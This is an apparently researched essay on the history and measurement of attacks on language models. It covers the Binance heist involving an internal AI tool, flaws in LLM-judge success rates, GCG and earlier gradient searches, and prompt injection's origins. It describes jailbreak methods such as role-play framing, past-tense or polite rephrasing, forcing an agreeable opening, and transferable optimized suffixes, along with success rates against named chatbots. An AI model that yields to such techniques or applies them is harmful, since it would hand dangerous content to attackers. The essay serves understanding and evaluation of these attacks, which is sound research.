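The most expensive incident to involve an AI tool is a poor example of either attack. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, writes of a "hijacked AI tool" and blames employees' "vibe coding" (having an AI system write their software). Both phrases might suggest that somebody fooled a language model.

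In June a Binance employee who wanted to install a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. The copy contained ordinary malware. Binance noticed it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that looked after the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets.

In September a second engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded an "assignment" containing malicious code. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 20 October the attacker used this engineer's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, then used the tool to compromise two colleagues' computers. Nine days later the attacker used one colleague's computer and credentials stolen from the other to empty the wallets. AsiaOne's *Binance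 hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the same sequence.

Neither account explains how the attacker got the tool to act. The attacker controlled an authorised employee's computer and may simply have given the tool orders that it was built to accept. That would not have needed a way around a refusal or instructions planted in a document. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits this explanation, but a company would probably do the same after a prompt injection. On the public evidence, the attacker misused an AI tool through a compromised computer to carry out the theft, which can't count as a documented jailbreak or prompt injection.

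The Binance hack is some evidence that attackers have easier routes than attacking a chatbot. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, listed the other steps: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. With billions of dollars at stake, the attackers relied mainly on methods that worked long before chatbots.

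Segal also called it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. A tool that can reach several employees' computers is valuable to an attacker, however they gain control of it. That strengthens the case for studying prompt injection, since planted text is one way they might do so, but it doesn't show that anyone used prompt injection here.

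### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Even when an attack has real attackers behind it, experiments on it can be unrealistic. To report a success rate for jailbreaks, a researcher has to decide which replies count as harmful. Early studies searched the reply for particular phrases. Most later studies use another language model as a judge. Rando and colleagues object that many of these judges count any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

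Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 100 requests for dangerous instructions, and it refuses 20, gives vague or wrong answers to 65, and gives usable instructions for 15. A judge that checks only for refusals would give a success rate of 80%, but an attacker would get what they wanted only 15% of the time. A reply that starts agreeably and then turns into nonsense is like the altered reviews that fooled a classifier but no longer made sense.

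Judges also make plain mistakes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite research in which they were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Even a fairly good judge can distort the result when real successes are rare. If $s$ is the true success rate and the judge is wrong about a share $e$ of both harmful and harmless replies, the measured rate is

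$$s(1 - e) + (1 - s)e$$

If an attack truly succeeds 5% of the time and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the measured success rate is 14% (4.5% real successes plus 9.5% false alarms), so about two-thirds of the reported successes are false. The judge's errors can also make a defence look better than it is. If a developer filters the chatbot's replies with a model similar to the judge, the filter removes the replies that the judge would have counted, and the harmful replies that both miss are left out of the score.

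Replacing the judge with a person helps only somewhat. Dyrmishi and colleagues could ask ordinary readers whether a review sounded positive, but Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether instructions for a bomb would work. Experts could tell, but they are expensive, and a researcher can't reasonably test the instructions.

Schwinn and colleagues also point out that some tests combine harmful instructions with copyright infringement in a single score. Some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text, so those models will produce it without any attack. Counting that output as a failure of robustness confuses a developer's choice of rules with its chatbot's ability to follow them.

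### Gibberish and ordinary language

The title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also holds for chatbots. Researchers have written programs that search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes a chatbot more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. Human jailbreakers write in ordinary language, for instance giving the chatbot a role to play or leading up to the request over several messages. Rando and colleagues report that these human attacks still outperformed the automatic ones.

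That reverses the situation with images, where automatic attacks consistently found worse failures than people did. As with word substitution, the attacker can't make tiny adjustments to text, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. Schwinn and colleagues say that automatic attacks often failed even against chatbots with no special defence. They mention research in which people found that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or phrasing it politely, was enough to get past most leading models of the time. Automatic searches had missed these weaknesses.

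An attack that looks like gibberish can still be realistic, since a malicious user has nobody to deceive. One skilled person could also find a working string and share it with thousands of others, who wouldn't need to understand it. The main practical drawback is that developers can respond to a published string. In 2023, one team showed that strings found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots, and companies soon updated some of the chatbots to resist them. Schwinn and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the updates made the models more robust or did something closer to hiding the weakness.

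The more important objection is that a weak search can make a chatbot look safe. If an automatic attack fails, the chatbot may be robust, or a person may still be able to break it in an hour. The most successful attacks Schwinn and colleagues cite, with success rates near 100%, combined human-designed prompts with an automatic search.

### Real problems that are hard to measure

Rando and colleagues say in the full title of their paper that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress". They presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of its four authors had helped shape the earlier debate. Carlini led the 2019 guide to testing defences, and Tramèr led the study of ad blockers.

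They argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. An image attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the label was wrong. Researchers could compare two defences under those rules, but still had not solved the problem after a decade. With chatbots, "harmful" has no formal definition and attackers have no agreed limits. A defender can't automatically search for the strongest attack, so passing a test may mean little. Companies also update commercial chatbots without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's experiment.

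Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems look harder because the field is finally studying real security instead of toy problems. Researchers could have adapted the small-change rule to chatbots, for example by allowing the attacker only a fixed number of extra words. They mostly chose to study attackers without such limits because real attackers don't have them.

The two positions are compatible. Gilmer and colleagues, and later Chen and colleagues, called for realistic attackers, and an unrestricted chatbot user is one. Rando and colleagues are complaining about measurement. A real security problem can be so badly defined that nobody can tell whether a new defence has reduced it.

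This is less of a problem for prompt injection than for jailbreaking, because the attacker's goal is often concrete. For example, the attacker may want an agent to send an email without permission, and a researcher can check whether the agent sent it. But a good experiment needs a realistic agent with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, so many researchers simulate one and let a language model judge the outcome.

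Rando and colleagues also record the view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than wrong labels. An image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never give a cat that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including a series of individually harmless replies. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they are concerned with the worst case, where they think researchers have made barely any progress and where rare failures do more harm as models become more capable.

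They propose, much as Chen and colleagues had four years earlier, that a paper should state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that readers should judge it accordingly. A demonstration against a real product can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. Work meant to advance understanding should use small, formal problems.

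Schwinn and colleagues propose testing a single, easily recognised kind of output, such as slurs. They also propose training a model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers would know that a successful input exists because they put it there, so an attack that can't find it is weak. This would replace a check that image researchers used to rely on. An attacker who can change a picture without limit can always fool a classifier, so if an unlimited attack failed, something was wrong with the experiment. Automatic attacks on chatbots often fail even without limits, and researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether the attack or the model is responsible. Schwinn and colleagues also want more work on open models that stay the same, so that others can repeat it.

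They acknowledge that this could widen the gap between research and real threats. A commercial chatbot may have filters on what users type and what the model replies, and may monitor how many requests each user makes, much as a Facebook post has to pass several layers of defence. An attack that extracts a key from a model without these defences may never get past the first filter. Even if a model doesn't reveal its key, a polite request in the past tense may still jailbreak it.

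Image researchers once accepted a similar simplification by studying small changes, with disappointing results. Schwinn and colleagues propose something more modest. They offer simple tests as a complement to realistic ones, and they see long-term insight as the main aim of robustness research. Nobody outside a laboratory wants the key used in such a test, but that matters only if someone presents a good score as protection against criminals.

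## Whether public chatbots or better methods moved the field

Spam has had real attackers for more than twenty years but never became the main subject of research on text attacks, so real attackers can't be the whole reason why chatbots did. Researchers explain the change differently. In a 2023 talk, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini pointed to how many people use a system, saying that the security of something no one uses doesn't matter, while the security of "something everyone uses matters a lot". In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a survey of attacks on language models, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) date the growth of the field to 2023, when researchers discovered that a model's safety training could be defeated by optimizers, programs that automatically search for an effective input.

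### Five explanations and what they predict

Public use and better algorithms are the two main candidate explanations. Three other changes happened at about the same time: developers trained models to refuse requests, models became more capable, and some chat models were released as open-weight, meaning anyone could download their parameters.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Millions of people began to use chatbots | Handmade attacks come first, and automatic ones follow |
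| Researchers found better attack algorithms | A stronger algorithm comes before the surge of interest |
| Developers trained models to refuse | Interest starts with the first models that refuse, even if the public can't use them |
| Models became more capable | Interest rises with each stronger model, even if few people can use it |
| Chat models became open-weight | Attacks that need a model's parameters appear soon after the first releases |

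Several of these can be true at once. For example, people use a chatbot partly because it is capable, and a company that plans to offer a model to the public has more reason to train it to refuse.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Programmers demonstrate and name prompt injection |
| October 2022 | Chen and colleagues post their proposal for realistic attacks on classifiers |
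| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Users share handmade jailbreaks |
| February and March 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA to researchers, and an academic team builds the chat model Vicuna from it |
| June 2023 | Carlini and colleagues report that existing optimizers mostly fail on Vicuna |
| July 2023 | Zou and colleagues publish an automatic attack that works |

ChatGPT's users began to get around its refusals within days of its release. Carlini and colleagues describe an early method in which users said they were studying the harms of language models and asked for examples of what a model should not say. Other users asked a chatbot to play a character, such as a racist film actor. These methods required no programming or knowledge of the model's parameters.

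*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented the automatic attack nearly eight months after ChatGPT's release. The handmade attacks came first, as the deployment explanation predicts, so a better algorithm can't have started the public's interest.

The problem studied in the two 2023 papers also came from users of public chatbots, who were already breaking them by hand. Carlini and colleagues write that there were many anecdotes about such attacks, but that it had been difficult to study them scientifically. Zou and colleagues observe that handmade jailbreaks take a lot of effort, and they set out to automate them. They justify publishing their method partly by noting that handmade jailbreaks were already easy to find.

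A weaker version of the methods explanation could still be true. ChatGPT may have made jailbreaks famous, but most academics may have started studying them only once they had an algorithm whose results they could measure and improve.

### Why the older optimizers failed

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two optimizers: GBDA, from 2021, and ARCA, which Jones and colleagues had published earlier in 2023 and which improved on several older methods. Each test started with a harmless conversation and a toxic phrase of one to three tokens that the optimizer tried to make the model produce. The optimizer could add 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question. An attack counted as a success if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

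| Model | Training | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Neither chat nor safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | Chat only | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Safety training seems to explain why ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA but only 8% on Vicuna when the added tokens came after the question. It can't explain why ARCA did no better on LLaMA, which had no safety training, than on Vicuna when the tokens came before the question. Part of the difficulty was that the added tokens were farther from the reply. Jones and colleagues had let the attacker write the words immediately before the model's output, but chatbot software always inserts a marker there, and when the tokens came first, the user's question also separated them from the reply.

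Carlini and colleagues built problems with known solutions to find out whether the models were robust or the optimizers were weak. For instance, a language model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model may continue with a closing bracket instead. They tried huge numbers of random strings in front of such words and recorded the rare continuations. They then tested whether the optimizers could find any string that produced the same continuation.

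They chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million. If one random string in a million works, the chance of finding at least one in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

which is about 63% for a million tries and 95% for three million. Blind search is therefore slow but dependable. ARCA solved only 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 30.6%.

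This shows that the optimizers were missing existing attacks. Carlini and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, so the result is indirect evidence about Vicuna. Further evidence came from chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. The standard gradient attack on images made all four such models produce toxic text every time, so their safety training didn't withstand every input. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimizer would find text that did the same.

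In June 2023, eleven researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities reported that the available methods for attacking chatbots with text mostly failed. They still thought the problem important enough to write about, which suggests that better algorithms were not what drew researchers to the topic.

### What the new attack inherited

Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture a month later. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the user's request as it is and adds a string of about 20 tokens after it. It searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If $x$ is the whole input and $t$ is an agreeable opening that repeats the request, the search tries to minimise

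$$L(x) = -\log p(t \mid x)$$

The idea is that a chatbot that has begun to comply will usually continue. People writing jailbreaks by hand had already used this idea by telling the chatbot how to start its answer. Carlini and colleagues had also used it in their attacks.

The search comes from older research on text. Because tokens are discrete, a gradient only roughly predicts which replacement will help, and three methods used it, each more carefully than the last.

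1. HotFlip (2017), an attack on text classifiers, replaced one token at a time with whichever alternative the gradient favoured most.
2. AutoPrompt (2020) used the gradient only to draw up a shortlist for one position. It then ran the model on the candidates and kept the best.
3. GCG draws up shortlists for every position in the string and tests a random selection from all of them.

Zou and colleagues call the last change "seemingly minor" and say that all the elements of their attack had existed in very similar forms. The best argument for the older research is that work on changing a classifier's output by swapping tokens had produced much of what the most influential attack on chatbots needed.

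However, GCG drew on one branch of that research. It has none of the synonym lists, grammar checks or similarity filters that distinguished attacks such as TextFooler, and its strings are mostly gibberish.

Zou and colleagues also ran AutoPrompt with their new objective, which helps show how much the improved search contributed. In the table, an exact string is a harmful text that the model had to reproduce word for word. For a harmful request, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as success.

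| Model and test | AutoPrompt (2020) | GCG (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, exact strings | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna, requests attacked one at a time | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna, one suffix tried on new requests | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 2, exact strings | 3% | 57% |
| Llama 2, requests attacked one at a time | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 2, one suffix tried on new requests | 35% | 84% |

On harmful requests to Vicuna, a search method from 2020 did almost as well as Zou and colleagues' new one. A better search therefore can't be the main reason they improved on the 6% and 8% success rates that Carlini and colleagues had measured for ARCA. The two papers used different tests, and making a chatbot agree to a request is easier than making it say a particular toxic phrase. Zou and colleagues succeeded partly because they chose a goal that suited a chatbot.

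For Llama 2, a chat model that Meta released in the same month, the better search mattered much more. A single suffix found with AutoPrompt worked on 35% of new requests, while one found with GCG worked on 84%. A researcher with only AutoPrompt, the 2020 method, could have broken Vicuna but would have thought Llama 2 fairly robust.

The result that attracted the most attention concerned commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues found suffixes using open models, then added them to prompts for models whose parameters they couldn't see. When they tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests, at least one worked for 86.6% of the requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Simply asking the model to start with an agreeable phrase had worked for 5.7% of the requests to GPT-3.5 and 13.1% for GPT-4. When one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds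 rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

This transfer depended on open-weight models. The search needs gradients throughout and compares about 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, so nobody could have run it on ChatGPT itself. Vicuna's developers had also trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which Zou and colleagues suspect is why the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5. In his talk, Carlini calls Vicuna an unintended surrogate for ChatGPT. Because the open model that made the research possible was partly a product of the public chatbot, it is hard to separate the effect of public chatbots from that of better methods here.

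Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had done this before, given how simple the method was. They suggest that earlier researchers had concentrated on fooling text classifiers, where the main difficulty was changing the text without changing its correct label. Fooling a film-review classifier with gibberish proves nothing, and researchers may have carried this thinking over to chatbots. Zou and colleagues add that extracting harmful content became a reasonable goal only once models were powerful enough to produce it.

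If they are right, the old threat model delayed a better attack. But this is their guess about other people's reasoning, and Carlini and colleagues had already dropped the requirement that the text make sense, yet their attacks still failed. The old habits persisted in the existing benchmarks for attacks on language models, which still used tasks such as sentiment and entailment, so Zou and colleagues built their own benchmark, AdvBench.

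### How many papers appeared each year

Research on attacks was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) counted more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since an earlier survey. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), which counts the papers cited in overviews of AI security, found that attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016 and that the gap widened from 2017 to 2022. It also shows a fall after 2022, which it attributes to the delay before overviews cite new papers.

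After 2022 nearly everyone in language processing turned to large language models. In *LLLMs* (2025), Kostikova, Wang and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of almost 250,000 papers for 90 keywords related to these models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) counted papers on automated red teaming, the use of software to test a system by attacking it.

| Papers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
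|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints with a language-model keyword | 5,726 | 13,361 | 27,700 |
| Share of papers at the EMNLP conference with such a keyword | 38% | 56% | 81% |
| Automated red teaming | 376 | 569 | 2,043 |

By 2024, four in five papers at EMNLP, where Chen and colleagues had presented their proposal, had such a keyword. Researchers tend to attack the models their colleagues use, so some growth in attacks on language models was inevitable. A new jailbreaking algorithm can't have caused the wider change. Nor can it explain the growth in papers about using language models for security work, of which *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024) collected 11 from 2022 and 109 from 2023.

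Kostikova and colleagues found that the share of preprints about the limitations of language models grew even faster than the share about language models as a whole. A growing share of the preprints on limitations dealt with security risks, but the mix of topics stayed fairly stable among the papers that the conferences accepted.

The red-teaming figures give more support to the methods explanation. They rose by half in 2023, more slowly than the preprints on language models, and then more than tripled in 2024, the first full year after GCG. But 2024 was only the second full year after ChatGPT, and researchers need time to start projects and publish them, so a surge that began with ChatGPT could have produced the same pattern. The review also used broad search terms, including "poisoning attacks" and "hate speech detection", so some of these papers have little to do with chatbots. Yearly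 totals are too coarse to separate the effects of two events eight months apart. A monthly count of attack papers for the first half of 2023 would be much more useful.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). They define safety as aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrower models in a separate category. A researcher who switched from attacking film-review classifiers to attacking chatbots would therefore move into the safety category, even if the method stayed the same. Some of the increase may come from people who were already working on attacks and changed targets.

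The best measure of GCG's influence comes from Iyer and colleagues, who collected 932 papers on attacks on language models from 2023 to mid-2026. Of these, 712 dealt with jailbreaking and 192 with prompt injection. GCG appears in 376 of the 932, or 40%, under 29 different names. But some of these papers may mention GCG only as a standard attack to compare against, and the collection begins in 2023, so it doesn't cover earlier work.

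The classification of attacks by Iyer and colleagues also shows how much of the field relies on ordinary language. They list 377 types of attack that aim to get past a model's safety training. About half of them work by persuasion, deception or manipulating the model's instructions, which people can do without an optimizer. (The list includes some types that Iyer and colleagues added themselves because no paper had described them.)

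Older lines of research continued alongside the new one. Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at the university has continued the list automatically and had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The additions for August 2026 include jailbreaks and prompt injections, but also many attacks on image models and at least one new text attack that uses only the model's decision. Rando and colleagues say that the field's focus has shifted to language models. The list suggests that the new work mostly added to the older work rather than replacing it.

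### Systems that people attacked before ChatGPT

If public use was enough to reorganise the field, earlier public systems should have done it too. Several of them had attackers.

Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat their words, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, before researchers could study it. Anyone could use Tay, and people wanted to make it post offensive messages, but it did little except chat, and research on attacking neural text models had barely begun.

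GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019, was almost the opposite case. Anyone could download its parameters, and Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short trigger phrases that made it produce racist text. Zou and colleagues note that triggers found on the smallest version also worked on a larger one. But the attackers were researchers, and few members of the public used the model. GPT-2 also had no training to refuse anything and could produce offensive text without a trigger, so the attack didn't get around any restriction. Gradient-guided search, downloadable parameters and some transfer between models were all available four years before GCG. That they led to an interesting paper without starting a new field is strong evidence that methods and open weights weren't enough.

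In June 2020 OpenAI gave developers access to the much more capable GPT-3 through an online interface (an API), with a waiting list that lasted until November 2021. The people who probed it for offensive output were mostly developers and researchers. At first it too had no refusals to bypass. Later evidence suggests that an automatic attack might have worked. Zou and colleagues cite a finding by Jones and colleagues that about half of a set of toxic three-token prompts found on GPT-2 also worked on a later commercial model from OpenAI. Capability had risen sharply by 2020, but most people couldn't use the model, and attacks on it attracted modest interest.

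Two systems from the following year had far more ordinary users. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, launched the chatbot Lee Luda in December 2020, and hundreds of thousands of people talked to it within weeks. Some users steered it towards sexual conversation, and it made hateful remarks about minorities. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021, amid complaints that the company had trained it on people's private messages. Much of the argument was therefore about privacy, and researchers abroad had little chance to test the system before it closed.

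AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, came closer to the later situation with public chatbots. In April 2021 its developer, Latitude, introduced a filter because some players had been generating sexual content about children. Other players complained that the filter blocked innocent stories. Players now had a rule to get around, and some had a reason to do so. But the rule applied to only one game, and outsiders could not examine the model or the filter.

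Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened to the US public in August 2022, is the hardest case for the view that public deployment alone moved the field. Users and journalists got it to make offensive remarks and to criticise Meta's chief executive. Meta had built in safeguards and published the parameters of smaller versions, so researchers could have attacked it directly. It was less useful than ChatGPT, and people had little reason to return after trying it. But ChatGPT appeared less than four months later, so researchers had little time to respond to BlenderBot 3.

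Companies had also begun to study the problem before the public could use their best models. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, begins its list of attack papers with two from 2022, followed by dozens from 2023. In one of the 2022 papers, Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had one language model write questions to provoke another. In the other, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to attack the company's models. These papers show that research on the topic could begin without a mass-market chatbot, though both companies were developing chatbots at the time.

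Prompt injection also came before ChatGPT. Rando and colleagues credit it to Riley Goodside and Simon Willison in September 2022. Goodside showed that user text could make GPT-3 ignore a developer's instructions, and Willison named the attack. Twitter users soon did the same to a GPT-3 bot that promoted remote work. The demonstrations mainly interested programmers because the target was a minor product and the result was a joke.

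ChatGPT was free, open to almost anyone, useful for many tasks and trained to refuse some requests. None of the earlier systems combined all four traits. One weakness of this comparison is that it includes only one system that changed the field. Anything else unique to ChatGPT, such as good timing, would fit the evidence equally well.

### What drew researchers in and what they needed

The comparison does help to separate public use from capability. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training in early 2022, and it had been selling access to closely related models through its API for months. Those models were nearly as capable, but the surge of handmade attacks came when OpenAI released one with a free chat interface. This suggests that the topic became central because of public use rather than capability, as Carlini said in the 2023 talk. Capability still mattered indirectly,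 because a chatbot as limited as BlenderBot 3 would probably not have kept its users.

Refusal training made jailbreaks possible, because a jailbreak by definition gets around a model's refusals. But refusal training can't explain prompt injection, which worked on GPT-3 because the model followed whatever instructions appeared in its input.

Academics also needed chat models whose parameters they could use for gradient searches, and suitable ones were available only from early 2023. Handmade attacks required only an account. Without those models, jailbreak research might have looked like content moderation research, with outsiders trying different wordings on a system they couldn't examine. The case for better algorithms is more limited. In the comparison with AutoPrompt, they made little difference on harmful requests to Vicuna but a large one on Llama 2, so they became more important as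 the targets got harder to attack.

Some common claims have only timing to support them. One is that GCG caused the growth in attack papers in 2024. Many of those papers used GCG, but the researchers might have studied chatbots anyway with handmade attacks. Another is that ChatGPT diverted attention from the reform that Chen and colleagues had proposed six weeks earlier. Some researchers did take up the proposal, and nobody can tell how many more would have if the field had kept attacking classifiers.

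Prompt injection is another useful test because it has depended less on algorithms. Rando and colleagues say that most such attacks still rely on handwritten instructions. Even so, Iyer and colleagues found that attacks that hijack a system or its tools grew from 5% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026. During that time, companies were giving language models access to email, browsers and other software. Wider deployment is a more natural explanation for the growth than better methods, though the evidence is again mainly that the attacks' share rose as deployment widened.
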